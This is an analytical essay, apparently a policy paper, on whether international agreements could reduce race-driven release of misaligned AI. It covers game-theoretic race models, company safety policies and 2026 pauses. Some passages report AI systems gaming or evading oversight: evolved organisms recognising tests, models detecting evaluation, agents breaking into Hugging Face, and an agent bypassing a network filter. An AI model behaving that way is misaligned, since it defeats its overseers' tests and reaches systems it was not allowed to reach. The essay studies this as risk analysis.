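# International agreements as a remedy for race-driven acceptance of AI risk

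## Two routes to releasing a misaligned AI, and what an agreement can change

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. Many AI researchers think that releasing a very capable misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. A common explanation of why anyone would release one is race pressure, meaning that a company or state expects to lose out if it moves more slowly than a rival. If so, an international agreement could help, because a developer loses less by being cautious when its rivals must be cautious too. Proposals range from shared tests before release to limits on computing power, checked by inspectors. How much an agreement could achieve depends on what the people who release a dangerous system know about it at the time.

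A misaligned AI system competently pursues aims its designers did not want. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes this from incompetence. A system meant to make money on the stock market is incompetent but not misaligned if it loses money by misjudging a share price, since it was trying to do what its designers wanted. Carlsmith compares a misaligned system to an employee who steals from the company, and an incompetent one to an employee who gives a bad presentation. Misaligned aims can arise because developers do not write a modern system's goals down directly. They reward behaviour they like, and as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Differences between those goals may affect the system's behaviour only after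 release.

### The two routes

On the accepted-risk route, decision-makers release a system although they know that it may be dangerously misaligned. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes a government in this position. The United States is about to build artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10%. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese domination. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds the system as the lower risk. If it had put the chance of a Chinese system below 10%, the same calculation would have favoured holding back, so an agreement could change the decision by lowering that estimate enough.

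On the undetected route, the decision-makers mistakenly believe that the system is safe. Carlsmith relays an example from simulated evolution, in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms replicated. He had the program test each mutant in isolation and delete any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating while it lasted. When Ofria randomised the test inputs, they evolved a way to evade deletion part of the time. Anyone who had looked only at the test results would have concluded that the limit worked, and a rival's promise to slow down would not have corrected the mistake. Current AI systems raise a similar difficulty. Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced ones can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adapt their behaviour. They add that experts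 disagree on whether developers would catch a misaligned system in time.

The two routes add up to the total probability that a given system is misaligned and gets out:

P(misaligned) × [P(undetected) × P(release if undetected) + P(detected) × P(release if detected)]

Here P stands for probability, and the terms inside the brackets all assume that the system is misaligned. "Detected" means that the decision-makers know the system may be dangerous, even if they have no proof. Race pressure directly raises the last term, P(release if detected), because a rival gives decision-makers a reason to release the system anyway. It has little effect on P(release if undetected), which is high with or without a rival because few developers hold back a useful product that they believe is safe.

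Rivalry can still affect the other terms indirectly. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would leave less time for alignment work and draw money and staff away from safety research. That would make misaligned systems more common and the tests for them worse. An agreement that gave developers more time might therefore also reduce undetected misalignment, but only if they used the time to improve their methods.

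### Carlsmith on why anyone would deploy such a system

Carlsmith's report, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, remains one of the fuller treatments of the decision to release a misaligned AI. He starts by asking why anyone would release one when the incentives favour safety. Unsafe products are expensive for those who sell them. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A sufficiently dangerous AI system could also kill the people who released it.

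Carlsmith divides the decision into what the decision-makers believe about the system and how they weigh the benefits and drawbacks of releasing it. Their beliefs may be wrong because they made little effort to gather evidence, their tools are weak, or the world after release differs from the test conditions. A system with long-term aims of its own may also have an incentive to behave well until release gives it more influence. Carlsmith worries about systems that perform impressively in testing but are still misaligned. Their usefulness makes them hard to resist, and good test results do not establish how they will behave in every situation they meet later. He does not expect developers to release systems that misbehave blatantly, since those are of no use to anyone.

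Even decision-makers with accurate beliefs about the risk may release a misaligned AI, because much of the harm would fall on others. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, where the emitter keeps the benefit and everyone shares the damage. He grants that the comparison is imperfect, since an AI catastrophe could hit the developer hard and immediately. But any single release may add only a little to the danger, and small risks accumulate over many releases by many developers. He adds that some people knowingly accept a real chance of their own death for power, national strength or scientific discovery.

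Competition makes this worse. Time spent on alignment could otherwise go to making systems more capable, so a developer that would have been careful with a secure lead may cut corners to keep up. That gives its rivals reason to do the same, which puts more pressure on the first developer. Carlsmith does not treat this spiral as inevitable. He notes that drug companies also gain by being first, yet drug safety has not generally collapsed, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces maintain a minimum standard. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the same explanation: in established industries, these mechanisms make companies bear more of the cost of their own safety failures. It warns that the minimum standard is lower for AI, because customers and regulators can hardly judge how safe a system is, and that companies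 can move abroad to escape national rules.

Rivalry is only part of Carlsmith's explanation. He lists keeping up with competitors and preventing others from deploying first as reasons to deploy, but also profit, power, prestige, solving social problems and the thrill of discovery. A government facing a pandemic might use a system it suspects is misaligned to design a vaccine, even if no other country had such a system. A rule against releasing suspect systems would cover this case, but an agreement that only eased fears about rivals would not.

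### Two dilemmas

Game theory can compactly describe the competitive part of the problem. A payoff is the total value of an outcome to a party. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. In the tables below, two states each choose to race or hold back, and the first number in each cell is State A's payoff.

In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. The following numbers are illustrative:

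| Prisoner's dilemma | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---:|---:|
| **State A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If State B holds back, State A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If State B races, State A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. State B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, which is the only equilibrium. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic scenarios for testing AI models, includes a defence minister in this position. A verifiable limit on autonomous weapons would benefit both countries, but the minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival keeps to the limit. Trust does not solve the problem, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back has the best opportunity to exploit that restraint.

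A trust dilemma has the same two choices, but each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and races only if it expects the other to race. The payoffs below come from Katzke and Futerman. Their table fits their description only if the column player's payoff comes first, so the order is reversed here to put the row player's first.

| Trust dilemma | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---:|---:|
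| **State A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing against a restrained rival now yields 2, while restraint would have yielded 10, because the racer also faces the dangers of an uncontrolled system or a war. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both equilibria, so each state needs some assurance that the other will hold back. If State A thinks that State B will hold back with probability h, restraint is worth 10h to State A and racing is worth 2h + (1 − h). Restraint is better once h exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be one half. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspection need not be perfect when both sides see a race as extremely dangerous.

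They regard a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone then loses security immediately, while the danger from misalignment lies in the future. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that either description can be right, depending mainly on how bad the states think a loss of control would be and how much the winner stands to gain.

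Both dilemmas assume that states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, which may not be true. In a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player earns 1 if both play safe and 2 if both play unsafe. This is a game known as Deadlock, in which the players gain nothing by agreeing to play safe. Over the whole race, however, unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two safe players earn 59 each regardless of that risk, while two unsafe players each earn 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding the loss, so mutual restraint earns more only when the risk exceeds about 13%. Governments that believe the danger is below such a threshold have no common interest in restraint for a treaty to protect.

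### What an agreement can change

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement has to change the payoffs. Suppose a treaty gives each state a 50% chance of detecting the other's cheating, and a detected cheater loses 8, for example through sanctions. In the first table, the expected payoff from racing alone falls from 5 to 1, below the 3 from joint restraint. The game becomes a trust dilemma. With these payoffs, each state holds back if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to do the same. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, so the penalty makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reaches the same result in a more detailed model of a monitored pause.

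The general condition is short. Let q be the chance that the other side detects cheating and F the loss to a detected cheater. A state does better by holding back when

h × (joint restraint − racing alone + q × F) > (1 − h) × (mutual race − holding back alone)

where the words in brackets stand for its payoffs. An agreement can work on four things in this expression: the gain from cheating, the chance of being caught, the loss from being the only one to hold back, and the value of joint restraint.

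Penalties reduce the gain from cheating, as does anything that makes coming first less decisive. The chance of being caught depends on what each side can see. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms and show that restraint is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a cheater can build a larger lead before the other responds. But openness can also expose secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing a state's other military secrets.

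A state loses less by holding back alone if it learns of cheating early enough to resume its own programme. Gan makes this a condition of any pause between rival powers, because in his model a pause lasts only while each can still respond to a secret advance by the other. Joint restraint is also worth more if the parties use the pause well. In Gan's model, both countries continue safety research while they stop advancing capability, which lowers the risk of catastrophe for each without giving the other an advantage.

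These four levers overlap with five conditions that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield say favour cooperation between companies: trust that others will cooperate, a large shared benefit, little loss for a party that cooperates alone, little advantage in defecting, and a bad outcome for everyone if all defect. A treaty can do least about the last condition, because the harm of an all-out race depends on the technology. But governments' beliefs about that harm can change, and so can how they see their incentives to cooperate.

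These agreements fall into three broad kinds. A deployment standard is a shared rule on the tests or safeguards a system must meet before release. The leading example is the set of commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Under mutual restraint, rivals agree to slow or stop a kind of AI development provided the others do too. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown to give safety research time to catch up. A verification-backed limit is a cap on development that inspectors or technical means can check, such as a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, combines such checks with mutual restraint. The United States and China would declare their computing power, admit inspectors to each other's data centres and pause together.

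## Whether competition is why companies and governments accept known risk

Anthropic, OpenAI and the US Department of War have each stated in writing that competition can justify taking more risk with AI. These statements are the most direct evidence that race pressure affects real decisions, but they need checking, because a company that accepts a danger looks better blaming a careless competitor than citing its own revenue. The two companies' statements can be compared with their conduct in 2026, when both stopped some of their work although no agreement required it.

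### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. If a model crossed a capability threshold, for example by being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards ready. PC Gamer quotes the original rule that, if the safeguards fell behind, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly allowed Anthropic to release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the stricter safeguards were in place. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says the old rules were meant to keep risk at an acceptable level.

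Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's pledge to adopt safeguards whether or not other developers did. Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company was preparing for pressure it expected, and no rival had yet forced it to release a model it thought unsafe.

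Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. They cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under the first promise, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Under the second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

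Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when race pressure is strongest. Anthropic is no longer obliged to pause in that case, but it still may. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the clause about a lead and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances.

Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (2026) gives a broader explanation than competition, listing three difficulties. First, the company's tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they made a weak case for asking others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the strictest safeguards would be very hard for one company to achieve alone. For example, Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need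 help from national security agencies. A rival's promise to slow down would not provide that help or improve the tests, though it might allow more time for both. Anthropic also reports that it had put an earlier set of safeguards in place by itself, at reasonable cost.

### When a rival's risk is an excuse

Version 3.0 also sets out how Anthropic may justify a release it considers dangerous. One method is "marginal risk analysis", which estimates how much danger a company's own system adds beyond what other systems pose anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic must describe the competitive landscape in a published risk report. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

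The argument works better for some dangers than for others. A terrorist who can already get help from a rival's unguarded model gains little from a second one. But each misaligned system adds its own danger. Suppose that rivals' systems carry a 10% chance of catastrophe and Anthropic's carries an independent 5%. The total risk is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5%, so Anthropic adds 4.5 percentage points. Without rivals, it would add 5, so their recklessness barely changes its contribution. To leave the world no worse off, Anthropic's presence would have to cut the risk from rivals from 10% to about 5.3%.

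Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, claims such an effect in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls it a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good safety practices to attract the same staff and customers. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. But he concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety, and that even its own safety standard is badly inadequate. If he is right, the marginal argument fails on its own terms.

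### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI adopted a narrower exception in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles severe risks. The company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the four conditions it set, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

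On a strict reading, the condition about overall risk would rule out releasing most systems that OpenAI suspected of serious misalignment, because they would add a danger of their own. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition, and a company under pressure might well decide in its own favor.

OpenAI may not keep the exception clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

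### "Imperfect alignment" at the Department of War

The clearest government statement comes from Pete Hegseth, head of the US defence department, now called the Department of War. In an AI strategy memo issued on 9 January 2026, he tells senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The memo is one of three coordinated memos that Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as setting a wartime pace for military AI.

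Hegseth does not define alignment. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) inserts "between humans and AI" when quoting the line, which makes it a statement about misaligned systems. That reading is natural in a document about AI, but the sentence appears under the heading "Speed Wins", between remarks on adoption rates and an order to measure how fast the department deploys new tools. Hegseth also uses "aligned" in its everyday sense, for plans that fit government policy. He may have meant AI systems whose aims are slightly wrong, or arrangements that are not yet perfect.

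On either reading, other orders in the memo make it easier for the military to adopt an unsafe system. Hegseth lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers". He creates a monthly board with authority to waive requirements not set by statute, and tells staff to approach trade-offs between risks as if the country were at war. He also wants suppliers to make their latest models available to the military within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them.

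The memo therefore mostly concerns how the military adopts models that companies have already released, and is weaker evidence about the decision to release a misaligned system. But it does show a government treating speed as a reason to accept known flaws, and its purchasing rules could pass that pressure on to developers.

An agreement might not change Hegseth's reasoning much. If adversaries slowed down, moving slowly would be less dangerous, but his stated aim is to extend an American lead and achieve "Military AI Dominance". A state that values dominance for its own sake has a reason to race even if its rival holds back, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The memo also contains no estimate of the danger from misalignment, so readers cannot tell how high it would have to be before Hegseth accepted a delay.

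### The pauses of 2026

Race pressure does not always keep a company from pausing alone. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Six days after that run restarted, OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers.

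The second pause was broader. In *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), the Press Trust of India reported that an agent had evaded a network filter during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It made the restart conditional on additional safeguards, so the length of the pause depended on how quickly the company could build them.

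OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Of these cases, this is the closest to the accepted-risk route, but OpenAI held the model back even though competitors were active and no treaty was in force.

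However, the flaw may have made that decision easier because it was blatant, and Carlsmith expects developers to hold back models with blatant flaws. A model that worked well but gave researchers subtler reasons for suspicion would be a harder test of OpenAI's restraint.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it went further, pausing the general release of new advanced models and delaying the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei described the extra six weeks as a proactive step and said no particular safety problem had caused the delay. Anthropic used the time to move technical staff to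 safety work and build computing systems that would better protect its models from theft.

The cost of these pauses is hard to quantify. Amodei called Anthropic's delays "costly", and they came at an awkward time for the company, which had entered the stock market on 19 November. Its valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day, then settled at around $1.3 trillion. Fortune (2026) identified a further limit on the summer pauses, since a company that slowed too much risked losing customers to a more capable competitor.

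OpenAI's competitors did not stop with it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Neither company could have developed its model in that time, so the launches do not show that either gained from the pause. The pause's effect on later models would be better evidence, but it would be hard to separate from everything else that determines how fast a company improves.

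Incidents, bad publicity and possible legal trouble had also given both companies reasons to stop. Thezvi makes a similar point about Anthropic, whose record he considers mixed. He says it sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into a good decision in ways outsiders cannot easily see. The pauses are still strong evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. But apart from OpenAI's open-ended September pause, they lasted for weeks, so they are weaker evidence about a delay of a year or more, during which a developer could lose its position.

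### Whether the race with China is real

American politicians often cite China as a reason not to slow down. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety in the United States could leave Americans "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that this picture of a race is mistaken because military AI capabilities keep accumulating, with no finish line at which one side has won. To make its lead permanent, the leading country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its rival's ability to do AI research or force it into lasting submission.

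They also argue that leads in AI are short because knowledge spreads. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that used extra computation to reason before it answered. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Companies can also train their models on answers from a competitor's model, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An American developer that speeds up may therefore help Chinese developers speed up too.

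Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept a lead for decades in some technologies, including stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips. They attribute those leads to factories, capital and manufacturing experience that are harder to copy than an algorithm. The strongest case for a lasting lead in AI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one and its advantage compounds. They doubt this would last, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress would still depend on hardware and electricity.

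Their argument weakens the case for racing regardless of the risk, but a temporary lead can still matter. If a rival is about four months behind, a six-week pause gives up roughly a third of the lead. That may matter to a government that fears a crisis next year, or to a company whose customers can switch next week. The argument also has little bearing on competition between American companies, which would continue even if the US government stopped worrying about China.

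Arbel and Tokson acknowledge a further difficulty, that belief in a race can create one. If each government reads the other's investment as preparation to dominate it, each will invest more and take the other's response as proof that it was right. Officials who act on that belief accept the same risks as they would in a real race. An agreement may have more effect here, because it can correct a false fear. Reliable evidence that the other side was holding back could persuade governments that prefer mutual restraint, as in the trust dilemma, to do the same. It would not persuade those who mention China mainly as an excuse, and Arbel and Tokson suspect that the race gives some developers a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety.

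### Reasons that would remain without a rival

Amodei gives three reasons against stopping or pausing AI development altogether: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. Only the first is about rivals. A simple inequality shows how the reasons combine. A decision-maker releases a suspect system when

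B + L > r × s × D

Here B is what the release would be worth without a rival, and L is the additional loss from letting a rival get ahead. D is the total damage of a catastrophe, r is the decision-maker's estimate of its probability, and s is the share of the damage the decision-maker takes into account. An agreement between rivals mainly reduces L.

Suppose B is 4, L is 6, D is 200 and s is 40%. The developer then releases the system if it estimates the risk at less than 12.5%. If an agreement reduced L to zero, that limit would fall to 5%. The agreement would prevent releases at estimated risks between 5% and 12.5%, but a developer that estimated the risk at 3% would release the system with or without it. An agreement's effect therefore depends on how many release decisions fall within that range.

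Commercial gain and social benefits would both be reasons to accept risk even without competition. A company without competitors would still earn money sooner by releasing sooner, and its investors would still want a return. Competition strengthens the commercial motive because customers who leave during a delay may never come back. The social benefits can also matter to people who care little about money. Amodei started as a biologist and entered AI because he expected it to speed up the search for treatments. A promise by China to slow down would give him no reason to value those treatments less. It might even make delay seem worse, since patients would have to wait longer for a rival's product too.

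Low estimates of the risk, r, may matter more. In another essay, Amodei calls the evidence of AI's risks "undeniable" and warns that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far off. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible, but he thinks careful developers can make the risks "very small". Thezvi replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if it is true. Even without competitors, a developer with Amodei's view could release a system that others consider unacceptably dangerous.

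The tests leave room for that disagreement. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it determined that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, beyond which its policy required a special case on misalignment. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Competition might bias such a judgement towards release, but so might pride in the model or the money already spent on it. An agreement could ease only the competitive pressure, unless it also gave the judgement to someone outside the company.

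The remaining term, s, is the share of the damage that the developer counts as its own. In the incidents of 2026, AI systems under test breached the computers of other companies, which had not agreed to take part. If the developer in the example above had to count all the damage, s would rise to 100% and the limit would fall from 12.5% to 5%, even if the rival kept racing. In this example, liability law could prevent as many releases as an agreement that ended the rivalry. It would work less well against a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for it.

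### How much an agreement could reach

The evidence supports the view that competition is one important reason for accepting known risk, but not the main reason in general. Its effect is clearest in how long companies are willing to wait and in the promises they won't make unless competitors do the same. An agreement could directly change those promises. If every leading developer met the same deployment standard, OpenAI could not point to a careless competitor to justify weaker safeguards. Anthropic's promise to match the precautions of safe competitors, and to delay until it has done so, would apply. Anthropic first requires strong evidence about those competitors, so private assurances would not be enough.

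Much of this would not require a treaty. The companies' competitor clauses apply to any leading developer, and several of the most important developers are American. A US law could bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together, although each could still cite competition from developers abroad. Anthropic suggests that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. An international agreement is most useful for addressing the fear, shared by Amodei, Vance and Hegseth, that a foreign adversary will take the lead if the United States slows down. Even then, it would need outside assessment of the risks and a way to hold developers accountable for harm, because companies that trust their own systems would otherwise continue to release them.

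## How formal models connect rivalry to accepted risk

Companies and governments say that competition makes them accept more risk, but their statements do not show how much more, or which kind of agreement would reduce that risk most. Researchers can answer both questions for a simplified race by using formal models. The results are useful for tracing how one condition, such as the number of competitors or a minimum safety standard, changes the risk a developer chooses to take, but they are not forecasts.

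### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

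A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. Leader is ahead of Laggard by Δ. If Leader chooses safety level s, Laggard can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Going just below it would give Laggard a payoff of almost s − Δ. Letting Leader win would give Laggard s × (1 − e) on average. Laggard therefore overtakes if

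s − Δ > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and it reproduces their average risk for two teams. Two capabilities picked at random lie μ/3 apart on average, so the average risk is 1 − μ/(3e) as long as μ is no larger than e.

Suppose Leader is ahead by 0.3. At e = 1 it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. At e = 0.5 it chooses 0.6, and the risk is 40%. Leader wins the race in both cases. It takes the extra risk at e = 1 because Laggard then thinks losing is as bad as a disaster and has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution, so Leader must stay ahead of a rival that might do so.

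The risk also depends on capability. If skill varies widely between teams (a high μ), a team gains little by cutting corners on safety, so the risk falls. If skill hardly matters, the only equilibrium is for every team to abandon safety. Armstrong and colleagues think policy can do little to change μ, because it depends mostly on the technology. They are more hopeful about lowering enmity through trust, shared discoveries or joint projects, and mention that teams could also agree to take more precautions than the race would otherwise allow.

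### Adding a safety floor

Armstrong and colleagues do not model such an agreement, so this example extends their model. Suppose that neither team may go below a safety level of 0.5 and that an inspector can enforce the rule. Enmity is 1 and Leader is again ahead by 0.3. If a tie goes to Leader, it can choose a safety level as high as 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and still win even if Laggard drops to the minimum. At that level, the risk of disaster is 20%, down from 70% without the agreement.

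The rule requires a safety level of only 0.5, yet Leader chooses 0.8. The floor works mainly by limiting how far Laggard can cut safety, which lets Leader be more careful than the rule requires. It also works between bitter enemies, since e is still 1. If two teams were equally capable, the floor would hold the risk at 50%, whereas without it they would drop safety to zero and make disaster certain. The floor cuts the average risk across all possible leads from 67% to about 21% when capabilities range from 0 to 1.

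A floor has an effect only if it is higher than the level Laggard would choose without it. At e = 0.5, Laggard would not go below 0.3, so a floor of 0.2 would change nothing.

The safety floor must also bind both teams. If only Leader had to obey the floor of 0.5, Laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and the risk would rise to 80%, which is higher than with no rule. A safety law in the leading country could have this effect if a less careful rival were close behind. A deployment standard works like the two-sided floor, and it needs a way to check the team that is behind.

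### More teams and more information

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. The table shows the risk of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, for e = 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---:|---:|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

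When teams know one another's capabilities, extra teams encourage risk-taking by narrowing the best team's average lead over the next, from 0.67 in a race of two to 0.33 in a race of five. When teams know nothing about any team's capability, extra teams encourage risk-taking because a team's recklessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins. Each of five equal teams wins only a fifth of the time, so each has less to lose by skimping on safety.

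However, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. A team then takes risks only if its capability is low, and such a team is unlikely to win against many others. At e = 0.5 and with capabilities between 0 and 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still conclude that merging teams is generally the most helpful way to change how many there are.

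The table also shows that knowledge can increase risk. Two teams that know they are level can each see that a small cut in precautions would decide the race, which they could not tell without knowing where they stood. In the two-team column, teams with no information already take every precaution, so learning about each other can only make them less careful. But when enmity and μ are both low, full information is safer than knowing only one's own capability.

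This could be a problem for a treaty, because inspections might reveal to each side how close the other is. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the same model. A lead raises a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead raises that chance. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, but those that are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high.

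The atomic bomb illustrates the danger of not knowing how far a rival has progressed. American scientists raced against a German programme that they thought might catch up, and Albert Einstein later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail. Whether such ignorance is also dangerous with AI depends on how researchers make progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness where a technology improves on an existing one, because everyone knows how to turn resources into success. News of a close race could therefore be dangerous if developers can reach superintelligence by scaling up known methods, but openness looks safer if they still need an idea that nobody has had. Inspectors could reduce the danger of disclosure by confirming that a project follows the rules without revealing how advanced it is.

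Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous the more the losing project affects safety, because neither state can ensure a safe outcome just by being careful itself. An agreement would then have to cover trailing projects as well as leading ones.

### Four outcomes for two states

In the race of 2013, teams can adjust safety by tiny amounts. Governments face a coarser choice, and in a preprint of May 2026 Roussel and colleagues let two states either race to superintelligence or pause. They use four variables:

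- Δ is the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely.
- C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence. Both states bear it, whoever built the system, and it can be larger than the value of winning.
- σ is technological uncertainty. When σ is low, a small lead almost guarantees victory. When it is high, the result is closer to a coin toss.

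In this model, the winning state's system escapes control with a probability of 15% if that state raced and 0% if it paused. A pause is therefore a delay to improve safety, after which someone still builds superintelligence. Racing gives a state a better chance of building it first.

Putting the payoffs of the two models on the same scale gives e = W/(1 + C), where e is enmity. A winner-takes-all race (W = 1) in which losing control is as bad as winning is good (C = 1) therefore corresponds to an enmity of 0.5. In the two-team example, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cut the risk from 70% to 40%. Greater fear of disaster has the same effect as less hatred of the rival, because both make Laggard less willing to gamble.

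Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes. The ranges of C below follow from the formulas in their appendix, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

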